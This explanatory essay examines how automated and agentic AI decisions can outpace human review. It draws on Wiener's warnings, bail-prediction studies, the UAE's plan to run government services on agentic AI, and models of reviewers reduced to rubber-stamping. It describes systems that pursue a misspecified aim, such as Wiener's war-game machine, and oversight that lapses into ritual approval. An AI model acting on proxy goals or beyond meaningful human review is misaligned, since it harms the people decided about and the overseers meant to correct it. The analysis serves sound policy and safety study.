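# Automated decisions that outpace human review: how errors spread and the case for a pause

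## Delegated judgement and the difference in speed

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, whether a bank should block a payment or whether an aircraft on a radar screen is hostile. Governments, companies and armed forces use it largely because software is cheap, consistent and quick. Its speed is also a long-running worry, because a program can make decisions and act on them faster than anyone can check them.

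In the US states of Arkansas and Idaho, for example, nurses used to assess how much help a disabled person needed at home, until the states replaced them with algorithms. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, reported in 2026 that people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care overnight. Courts eventually ordered the states to stop using the systems.

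The program in this example is an automated decision system, which means software that uses fixed rules or a learned model to make, or in practice settle, a decision about a person or an action. Software settles a decision in practice when, for example, an official still signs the form but nobody in the office ever changes the figure the program produced. The nurse exercised judgement, which means deciding a case by weighing its particulars, including reasons that no rule or data field captured. A nurse who learns that a patient's daughter has just moved away can take that into account, but a program can do so only if somebody gave it a place to record the fact. Review is a person's examination of a decision with enough time, evidence and authority to change it, so a glance at a screen before pressing "accept" does not count.

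Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's role by its position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision, as when a nurse must agree to every new care allowance before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the allowances take effect automatically while the nurse watches and intervenes in exceptional cases. A human over the loop sets the aims and checks overall results. In home care, this might be a department head who sets the budget and reads a quarterly report. A person further from the loop can cover more decisions but sees less of each case. Which position is workable depends partly on review capacity, the number of decisions the available people can properly review in a given time.

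### Wiener's argument about time

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He attributed this belief to the man in the street, who concluded from it that people can step in and change what a machine does whenever they like.

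Wiener granted that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they build, but he doubted that they would do so in time. Machines already acted far faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks, so a machine no cleverer than its owner might finish a job long before the owner had worked out how the machine was doing it. Human criticism, he wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver who reacts to danger too late to keep the car from hitting a wall.

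Machines that learn make the delay longer. Wiener's example was a program that plays checkers (draughts). The simplest version scores each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of those remaining, and plays the move with the highest score. The learning version also stops from time to time to work out which weights would best have matched the games it won, then continues with those. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the factors and the method of adjustment, but not the final weights. Wiener concluded that designers and operators lose sight of many of the steps by which such a machine arrives at its moves. Anyone who wants to object to the machine's policy first has to work out what it is, and the machine keeps playing while they do.

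Wiener argued that a switch would not solve this, because control needs information as well as a means of acting. He compared having a switch without that information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but patients cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. He also used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. The boy might have drowned if he had had to search his master's library for the right charm.

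His most useful illustration is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. It turns out bottles that nobody will buy, and he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner's problem is that he finds out too late that the bottles are not selling. The factory is doing what he told it to do, and the off switch worked throughout those six months. Speed makes the delay more expensive, since a line running twice as fast leaves him with twice the unsold stock over the same period.

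Wiener concluded from this that if a process is so "fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene before it is complete, whoever starts it had better be sure that the aim they gave it is the one they really want. He thought the military case was the gravest. Designers could not train a machine for nuclear war on real experience, because enough of it would probably have wiped out humanity, so they would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points with a strategy that destroyed the country.

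Wiener argued that people and machines work on different time scales and do not coordinate easily, and that the same difficulty arises whenever two agents of very different speeds act together, whichever is slower. He also applied this to scientists, who work for a few decades within a process that lasts centuries, and he warned against assuming that people do better the faster they rush to use new powers.

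Wiener offered no measurements, and his examples are a fable, a disease and an imagined factory. He established only that oversight after a process starts is worth little when the process acts faster than people can understand it and nobody can undo what it does. Many automated decisions do not meet both conditions. If an agency cuts a care allowance by mistake and notices within a week, it can restore the allowance and the harm may be small, but it cannot give back the help that a patient went without for a year. The argument is therefore stronger the longer a fault runs and the less of its effect can be reversed, but Wiener's article gives no way to estimate either.

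### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the checkers program, as Wiener later noted in *God and Golem, Inc*. Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are its programmer's or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's rules. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he held, nothing comes out that has not gone in. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives the fuller wording, in which Samuel inserted "Wiener to the contrary" before that last point.

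Samuel held to this for the rest of his career. *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article (Burck, 1964), reported Samuel's explanation of why his own program consistently beat him. The program used no technique that a person could not know, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. Samuel expected that machines would one day rewrite their own rules and program one another, but only after people had shown them how. He thought people would gain understanding, and so control, in the process. In comments drafted for a fellow academic, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people who blamed the computer for human failings.

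This reply reasonably explains where a machine's aims come from, and it means that an official cannot excuse a bad decision by saying that the computer made it. But it barely addresses the question of delay. The bottle factory has no will of its own and follows its owner's instruction exactly, yet he is still ruined. Wiener could accept everything Samuel said about the origin of machine behaviour and still deny that people can correct it in time. Samuel's account of his defeats at checkers supports Wiener's point, since a person who needs years to repeat an analysis cannot check it during the game. Samuel expected human understanding to grow along with the machines, but he gave no reason to think it would come before the machine had acted.

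Burck describes an article in *Science* by David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, who also feared that military computer systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any judgements. They thought, too, that a neat, decisive answer from a machine would tempt people to skip the value judgements in a problem. Burck found their case one-sided and drawn "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation", though he allowed that it made a valid point. He replied that military experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that a company which handed its responsibilities to a computer would lose business to smarter competitors. The argument from competition is weaker than he supposed, because a benefits office has no competitors, and competition in war or stock trading may reward those who spend the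 least time waiting for human judgement.

### Weizenbaum on tasks that should stay with people

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a different objection in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *The Limits of Computation* connects the book's argument to ELIZA, the program he had written in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist in typed conversation. The book separates deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to it, deciding is for Weizenbaum a computational activity that somebody can in the end program. Choosing is the product of judgement, which takes in things that are not mathematical, emotions among them. (In ordinary usage, and in the definition of an automated decision system above, "decision" covers both.)

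In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that they might even arrive at "correct" ones, but he argued that "they ought not be given such tasks." According to Just Tech's summary, his reason was that computers will always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom, which important decisions require.

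Whether Weizenbaum's position is persuasive depends on what one thinks a decision is for, and measuring accuracy cannot settle that. If only the outcome counts, a hospital that follows him and turns down a more accurate program accepts that it will wrongly detain more patients than it needs to. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had even written of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". If a patient or a defendant is also owed a decision by someone who understands what it means to lose one's liberty, and who can answer for the decision, then even a correct result from a machine does not give them all they are owed.

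Weizenbaum's distinction is also clear at the two ends but less helpful in mixed cases, which are very common in public administration. A program can count how many times a day a patient needs lifting, but the same care assessment includes judging how much weight to give to loneliness, or to the exhaustion of a husband who does the lifting, and that looks more like choosing.

Weizenbaum had a further reason for drawing the line early. Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes his observation that once an organisation has built computers thoroughly into its structure, it can't remove them without fatally damaging the whole, so introducing them may be an "irreversible commitment". Wiener's irrevocable process was a single run of a machine, whereas Weizenbaum's is the organisation's reliance on computers, which may last long after anyone remembers choosing it.

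### Three claims that people run together

Someone who objects to an automated decision may mean that the machine decides worse than a person would, that it decides too fast for anyone to check, or that it should not decide the matter at all. Each objection can be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

Testing whether a machine decides worse than people requires comparing them on the same cases. For home care, one would give the cases to both the program and nurses and count the mistakes of each. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist whom Burck quotes, said that a human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, while a computer deals only with the situations its programmer anticipated. That is a reason to expect machines to do badly, but the prediction may hold for one task and fail for another, and a better program can remove the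 objection.

A more accurate program does not remove the objection about speed. Suppose the program makes half as many mistakes as the nurses but handles a year's cases in an afternoon. The remaining mistakes all take effect before anyone has read a file. The strength of the objection depends on how long a fault runs before a person with authority learns of it, and how much of the damage that person can then undo. The agency can address the problem without making the program more accurate, by running it more slowly, adding a waiting period before decisions take effect, or making their effects easy to reverse.

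Making a program more accurate or slowing it down does not answer the objection that a machine should not decide at all. Weizenbaum would still reject a program that sentenced offenders accurately, slowly and with a right of appeal, and the only remedy he would accept is to leave sentencing to judges. Much public argument answers the wrong objection, as when an agency responds to a complaint about speed with a study of accuracy, or offers a waiting period to someone who thinks that only a person should pass sentence.

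### The United Arab Emirates plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a plan that raises all three questions across a whole state. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister, said that within two years 50 per cent of the government's sectors and services would run on "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making", in the words of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps towards a goal, including actions in other computer systems, with little or no prompting between steps. "AI is no longer a tool," the sheikh said, according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026).

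Accounts of the human role differ somewhat. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who call the plan reckless, describe the systems as working without human intervention. *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, refers to "minimal human intervention", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI* refers to "centralized oversight". These accounts suggest that people would be over the loop for most of the work, and perhaps on it for some, but that officials would not approve each case. The 50 per cent is a share of sectors, services and operations, not of decisions, and it does not distinguish the renewal of a parking permit from the refusal of a pension.

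The government also intends to assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI tools, News On AIR reported. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh object that speed of adoption is a measure for vendors, and that a government's first responsibility is a duty of care. They imagine a migrant worker who loses his residency because a system cannot parse his employer's filings. An official who approved each refusal might catch that, but one who checked overall results would see almost no change in the renewal rate. In May, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* still put the target at half of government sectors and services within two years.

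## When automated decisions are worse than human ones

For more than seventy years, psychologists have compared experts with formulas on the same cases. Most of the results favour the formula, so anyone who objects to automated decisions on grounds of accuracy has to account for that evidence.

### Formulas and experts

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, brought the comparison between human and mechanical prediction to wide attention with a book in 1954. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, which he wrote with Grove four decades later, distinguishes two ways of making a prediction from a file about someone. In the clinical method, a person reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation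 produces the conclusion from the same data. Across 136 studies of many kinds of prediction, Grove and Meehl found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical one.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results of separate studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than human ones. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half the formula had no large advantage.

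Even a commercial product can have only a very small advantage over people. COMPAS is a widely used American program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice, predicted reoffending within two years with 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

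Both methods in Meehl's comparison start from the same file, so the studies measure how well people combine facts, not how well they gather them. A nurse who visits a patient at home may gather better information than any form would, even if a formula would then combine it better than the nurse. The research supports using a formula for the last step of an assessment much more strongly than it supports also replacing the visit with a web form.

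One likely reason for the formula's advantage is that it always gives the same answer to the same file, which people often don't. Lucia Reisch, a behavioural economist at Cambridge Judge Business School, says algorithms often outperform experts partly because their decisions have less of this inconsistency, or "noise", but adds that an algorithm is likely to pick up any bias in the data it learns from.

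Speed is also an advantage of automated decisions when people are waiting. If a benefits office receives 120 claims a day and its staff can decide 100, the backlog reaches 5,000 claims after a year of 250 working days, and a new claimant waits ten weeks for an answer. Someone entitled to the money has in effect been wrongly refused it for those ten weeks, even if the official then decides the claim perfectly. Comparing only the accuracy of finished decisions leaves out this harm.

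### The New York bail study

The best-known modern comparison concerns bail. Shortly after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, where the average stay in New York City was about two months. Under New York law, judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The decision therefore rests on a prediction, which can be checked against court records if the defendant is released.

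In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the information available to judges, such as the current charge and past record, and tested it on cases not used in training. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent missed a court date.

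The judges might have known the risk and released these people anyway, out of leniency. To test this, the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones. Who hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. If judges rank defendants correctly, a stricter judge should detain everyone a lenient judge would, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would let go. In practice, the extra detentions came from the whole range of risk. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have drawn all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only about a third came from that group.

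These errors led stricter judges to jail more people than necessary. They jailed 13 more defendants in every 100 than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 per cent. If they had detained people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 more in every 100. This finding is fairly secure because it involves only people whom lenient judges released, and the records show what those people did.

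The study's most quoted figures are less secure. They come from a simulation in which the model's ranking replaces the judges' decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that releasing defendants at the same rate as the judges would lead to 24.7 per cent fewer missed court dates, which they call "crimes" in the New York results. They also estimated that the courts could instead have jailed 41.8 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. But the simulation releases some defendants whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers estimated it from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records.

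That works only if the jailed and released defendants were alike in everything the records leave out. Suppose a judge jailed a man because he told the court he was about to leave the state. The simulation would judge his risk by released defendants with the same charges and past, which would make releasing him look safer than it was. The researchers found similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden facts, and a similar pattern among 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties. They presented the figures as a measure of possible gains and did not propose that courts let an algorithm decide.

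To test the value of human judgement further, the researchers trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. This model captures how a judge usually responds to a given kind of case. If judges depart from their habits because they have noticed something important, they should do better than the model, but they did much worse. Whatever moved them in individual cases, perhaps mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly added error.

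This finding is a problem for the view that human judgement is valuable because it can weigh what the data leave out, since here the unrecorded reasons made decisions worse on average. An average can hide exceptions, though. A judge may be right in the one case in a hundred where an unrecorded fact is decisive, but make more errors on a whim in the other ninety-nine than that knowledge prevents. The finding also covers only the prediction of one recorded outcome, and many decisions about people have more than one aim.

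### How a good prediction becomes a bad decision

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue against using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction, a practice the bail study might seem to support. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples of the practice and examined eight influential ones, including a hiring platform, a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment, and COMPAS. They identified seven recurring flaws that they think better engineering cannot easily fix, and concluded that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids them.

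One of these flaws is that the system predicts something other than what its owner cares about. ImpactPro, from the health company Optum, helps choose patients for a programme for people at high medical risk. No database records medical need directly, so the tool predicts healthcare costs. Patients who struggle to get treatment cost less than equally sick patients who get it easily, so the tool can predict costs very well and still pass over people who need help. Checking its predictions against actual costs would not reveal the problem. COMPAS similarly uses re-arrest or a missed court date as a proxy for risk, and re-arrest depends partly on where police patrol.

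Another flaw appears when a system is applied to a population unlike the one in its data. Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for bail decisions. Its designers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. According to Wang and colleagues, violent reoffending in some places that use the PSA is more than ten times rarer than in those cases, so too many people are detained. Judges there see the same warning, but one that meant a one-in-five chance of violence in the original data might mean a one-in-fifty chance where they work.

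Conditions can also change over time. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School had generative AI models run companies in a simulation of the car industry. The models designed strong products and controlled costs faster than people did, but failed when the market changed unexpectedly. The psychologist Ulric Neisser expected computers to have this weakness, though newer models might handle such changes better.

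Some facts never enter the system. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that judges in Utah also read a sworn statement, usually by the arresting officer, with a paragraph or two about what happened, which is not used to calculate the score. Utah's software also could not produce a score for some people with criminal records in other states because it could not read those records, whereas a person handling the same file could call the other state.

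An accurate prediction may also be a poor reason to act. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems, while the official who uses one has to choose what to do. A bail score estimates what a defendant will do if the judge releases him without cash bail, the money that a defendant must deposit to go free. It does not estimate what he will do if the judge demands bail. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups according to both possibilities:

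| If released without bail | If the judge sets cash bail | What bail achieves |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | No new arrest | Nothing, at a cost to the defendant |
| New arrest | No new arrest | It prevents a crime |
| New arrest | New arrest | Nothing, at a cost to the defendant |
| No new arrest | New arrest | It makes matters worse |

A perfect risk score would give the same high mark to the defendants in the second and third rows, although bail helps with only one of them. The last row could also happen, since Wang and colleagues cite research in which higher bail increased reoffending. A jailed defendant might, for example, lose the job that was keeping him out of trouble. A judge who sets bail for everyone with a high score is assuming that bail works, but the score is not evidence that it does.

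People also adapt to a rule once they know it. Officials once considered allocating donated kidneys using a score based on how long each patient would probably live after a transplant. Patients would have scored better if their kidneys failed at a younger age, so the rule would have weakened their incentive to protect their kidneys.

Finally, the rule itself may be unlawful, as was the method Australia's Robodebt scheme used to claim debts from people on welfare. If software applies such a rule correctly, a test that checks the output against the rule will find no errors, even though every decision that relies on the rule is legally wrong.

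### Are people any better?

Human officials can make most of these mistakes too. They can confuse cost with need, carry habits from one town to another, or jail someone whom jail will make worse. Wang and colleagues mainly target developers' claims that their products are accurate, fair and efficient, so in the 2024 journal version they say that the practice fails "on its own terms". That is a fair way to test those claims, but an agency can't learn from it whether its decisions will improve if it drops the tool. Nor can we tell from the eight influential systems they chose how often such systems fail in general.

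Their point about efficiency is harder to answer by pointing to human faults. People need a way to contest decisions about them, and a proper appeals process requires staff and time. An agency that counts the savings from automation but not the cost of hearing appeals is comparing the full cost of a human service with only part of the cost of an automated one.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi argue that putting a case into data changes the decision, so machines are not simply doing the same job as people with fewer mistakes. Things that are easy to count gain weight, and the reasons behind what a person did tend to disappear. They accept that people often decide badly, but dispute the "awful human" argument that machines will decide better because people are biased, slow and erratic.

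They also question what accuracy means. Whether a defendant committed a crime has a correct answer, but the right length for a sentence depends on what you think punishment is for. A program may predict reoffending well, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh reoffending against fairness to the offender. An agency that reports a more accurate sentencing tool has usually made that choice already, perhaps without noticing. The same problem limits Meehl's research, because comparing people with formulas requires an outcome to score them against.

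They argue that consistency, though usually praised, makes bias more harmful. Human bias varies from one decision maker to the next, so a candidate whom one prejudiced manager rejects can apply elsewhere, but may have nowhere to go if every employer uses the same biased program. Inconsistent bias is difficult to detect, however, and an employer has to correct it one manager at a time, whereas consistent bias leaves a pattern in the data and one change may remove it. In the bail simulation, the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail even fell. Consistency is therefore an advantage mainly where somebody looks for the pattern and can act on it.

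Solove and Matsumi were cautious about what machines could do at the time, and part of their argument may become outdated. A score with nine inputs cannot use an officer's written account, but a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, can process it. Imai and colleagues used such a model to account for the Utah statements in their analysis. Language models may reduce the problem of missing fields when someone has written the fact down, but they don't help with facts that come out only in conversation.

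### Two trials with real judges

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids much of the guesswork in the bail simulation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 first arrests. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation either to set cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. In the rest, the judge decided without them. The researchers then recorded who missed court, who faced a new criminal charge and who faced a new violent one.

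The researchers counted two kinds of mistake. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on release, and a false negative is release for someone who then got into trouble. The tool made no significant difference to how often judges made these mistakes. Judges disagreed with its recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when they had not seen it and in about 25 per cent when they had. These figures show little sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

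No court let the tool decide alone, so its performance was harder to measure. When a judge set bail but the tool recommended release, nobody could observe what would have happened if the defendant had been released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the most and least favourable results consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, the tool alone produced substantially more false positives than the judges. It was also significantly less accurate overall on violent crime. The differences in false negatives were generally not statistically significant.

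Whether the judges or the tool did better overall depends on how bad one thinks each mistake is. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judges if a needless bail order counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the data favoured the judges even if a needless order counted as only about a third as bad. The tool was not clearly preferable at any weighting the researchers tried. They used interim data covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases and described the results as an illustration of their method.

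The result is compatible with the New York study because the two measured different things. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate constant and tested how well a model ranked defendants. The Wisconsin trial tested a recommendation, which also depends on where officials set the line between release and bail. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while judges working without it set bail in about 25 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of defendants went on to face a violent charge, so on that outcome a harsher line was almost bound to create more needless bail orders. A tool can rank people well and still produce bad decisions if officials set the line in the wrong place. The New York model was also trained on a very large set of local cases, whereas the PSA uses the same nine facts everywhere.

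The pattern was reversed in the Utah trial of 9,855 cases, where judges were harsher than the PSA. Without the tool, they set cash bail against its recommendation of release in 52.7 per cent of all cases. With it, that share fell to 46.1 per cent. The Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing, which may have made them more cautious, although the trial did not test that. Imai and colleagues found that the more weight one gives to the burden of cash bail, the stronger the case for giving judges the tool. Utah and Wisconsin use the same scores, but each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning them into recommendations, so an accuracy study from one court is weak evidence about another.

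Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model, on the Wisconsin cases. They gave it the facts the PSA uses and told it to balance the risk of unnecessary jail against the risks of release. It was harsher than the judges and made more mistakes overall, again because of needless bail. Far more capable models have appeared since 2024, so this result is out of date. It is also a poor test of judgement, because the model received a list of characteristics without the officer's account or anything said at the hearing.

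### Fewer errors each time, more errors in total

A system can be more accurate than the people it replaces and still produce many more wrong decisions, because it decides so many more cases. Suppose that officials decide 2,000 cases a day and get 5 per cent of them wrong, which is 100 errors a day. A program with a 2 per cent error rate replaces them, and because each decision now costs almost nothing, the agency expands its use to 100,000 cases a day. The program then makes 2,000 errors a day.

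| | Decisions a day | Error rate | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 1,900 |
| Program, same volume | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 1,960 |
| Program, expanded | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 98,000 |

The risk of a mistake for any one applicant has fallen by more than half, but the number of mistakes per day has risen from 100 to 2,000. An agency can truthfully report a lower error rate while its complaints office struggles with the additional mistakes.

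The program makes more errors than the officials did, but it also makes 96,100 more correct decisions each day, so the larger number of errors does not prove that the expansion was a mistake. If the extra cases are benefit claims from a backlog, most of those people get money they were waiting for. If the extra cases are fraud checks on people whom nobody would otherwise have investigated, the program may falsely accuse or wrongly clear 2,000 people a day, and the people it correctly clears gain nothing from the check.

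Making more decisions does more good only if the benefit of the correct ones outweighs the harm of the wrong ones. Let *N* be the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *b* the benefit of a correct decision and *c* the harm of a wrong one. The net benefit is *N* × [(1 − *e*) × *b* − *e* × *c*], which is positive as long as *c* is less than (1 − *e*)/*e* times *b*. At a 5 per cent error rate, this means a mistake must do less than 19 times as much harm as a correct decision does good. At 2 per cent, the limit is 49 times. If the harm exceeds the limit, each extra decision makes things worse on average, even if the program is more accurate than the officials it replaced.

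The calculation treats the harm of a mistake as fixed, but the harm depends on how soon someone corrects it. If the agency's staff can correct 100 mistakes a day, they can keep up with the officials' errors. After the expansion, they fall behind by 1,900 mistakes a day, so the average mistake lasts longer and does more damage.

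## What happens to human review when decisions arrive too fast

If a program makes mistakes faster than an agency can correct them, the agency might try to prevent them by having an official approve every decision before it takes effect. The strength of this safeguard depends largely on how long the official can spend on each case.

### The arithmetic of review capacity

Suppose an agency employs 20 reviewers who each spend six hours a day reading cases, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Each reviewer can handle 36 cases a day, so the team can handle 720. If the program makes 100,000 decisions a day, as in the earlier example, the team can properly review 0.72 per cent of them.

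If the agency's rules still require a signature on every decision, the team has 432,000 seconds to divide among 100,000 cases, or 4.3 seconds each. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, that is enough time for about 17 words. The agency can shorten its reviews or hire more people, but it would have to go a very long way in either direction:

| Time per case | Cases 20 reviewers can cover in a day | Reviewers needed for all 100,000 |
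|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 720 | 2,778 |
| 5 minutes | 1,440 | 1,389 |
| 1 minute | 7,200 | 278 |
| 4.3 seconds | 100,000 | 20 |

An agency that could afford 2,778 reviewers would have much less reason to buy the program. Ten minutes per review is an assumption. An official can check in seconds whether the address on a parking permit matches a register, but may need days to review an accusation of fraud.

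At the 2 per cent error rate assumed earlier, the program makes 2,000 wrong decisions a day. If the reviewers pick 720 cases at random and spot every mistake in them, they will stop about 14. They would stop more if they could identify the doubtful cases without reading the files.

The agency also has to decide how to handle the other 99,280 cases. It can hold them until a reviewer has time, which protects people from unchecked decisions but creates a backlog that grows every day. It can let the decisions take effect without a signature. Or the reviewers can sign them unread, which lets through the same mistakes but leaves a record that an official approved each one.

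### Authority without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a general model of this problem. The paper is about companies where AI agents write software, automated tests check it and a person gives final approval, but the model fits a benefits office equally well. In the model, *G* is the rate at which decisions that need approval arrive, and *H* is the rate at which people can meaningfully verify them. In the example above, *G* is 100,000 a day and *H* is 720.

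As long as the rate at which decisions arrive (*G*) is no greater than the rate at which reviewers can evaluate them (*H*), reviewers can understand each decision, and it is fair to hold them responsible for it. As *G* rises above *H*, they have less time for each decision. Once *G* passes some multiple of *H*, which Romanchuk and Bondar call τ (tau), reviewers no longer have the minimum time they need to work out what a decision rests on and how it could go wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that reviewers then stop examining the cases and rely on signs that all is probably well, such as a row of passed tests, so that approval becomes a formality, which they call ritual review.

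They call the result a responsibility vacuum, meaning a decision that has taken effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it in the time available. In the benefits office, the reviewers have the authority to decide but only 4.3 seconds to do so. The engineers may understand the program they built, but they have no power to grant a claim and have never seen the file. Nobody has broken a rule, and the problem is hard to detect afterwards because the log records the same approval whether the reviewer read the file or only glanced at it.

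Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the threshold, τ, exists, but they don't measure it. They say it varies with the difficulty of the decisions and the reviewers' expertise and tools, and that their argument requires only that τ exist, whatever its value. That is enough to support the claim that some volume of decisions will overwhelm any fixed number of people. But they also make the stronger claim that review collapses suddenly at the threshold, in "a phase transition in the decision regime", which doesn't follow from the existence of a limit.

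Whether the collapse is sudden depends on how reviewers divide their time. Suppose the number of cases doubles from 720 to 1,440 a day, and nobody can understand a case in less than eight minutes. If the reviewers spread their time evenly, each case gets five minutes, and the number they properly review drops from 720 to zero. If they instead give ten minutes to half the cases and sign the rest unread, they still properly review 720. Real reviewers probably do something in between, but we would have to measure how they spend their time to know what.

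The model also assumes that every decision needs its own signature and that the organisation values speed over depth. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions, or for the system itself, instead of requiring a signature on each decision. This is more honest than having people sign 100,000 decisions a day, but it changes what the responsible person can answer for. An official in charge of 10,000 refusals can explain how the agency tests its program, but probably not why a particular family lost its income.

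They argue that adding automated checks makes the vacuum worse. Reading a check's green tick takes a moment and reading a file takes minutes, so a busy reviewer who gets more ticks will spend less time on files. Over time, reviewers may also get used to working without the files and become less able to use them, which would lower *H* itself. This is plausible, but it concerns how well reviewers understand the decisions, not how many are wrong. Ten good automated checks might stop more mistakes than a hurried reviewer, even if the reviewer ends up understanding less.

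### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the measurements missing from the model. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it into the product. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

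To estimate the effect of AI on output, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they began using AI tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose use of AI had not changed, to account for anything that affected everybody, such as a holiday. The size of the effect is uncertain because the company did not assign the tools at random, but output certainly rose, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

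Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The figures on review are plain trends over time, without the comparison between developers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
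| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

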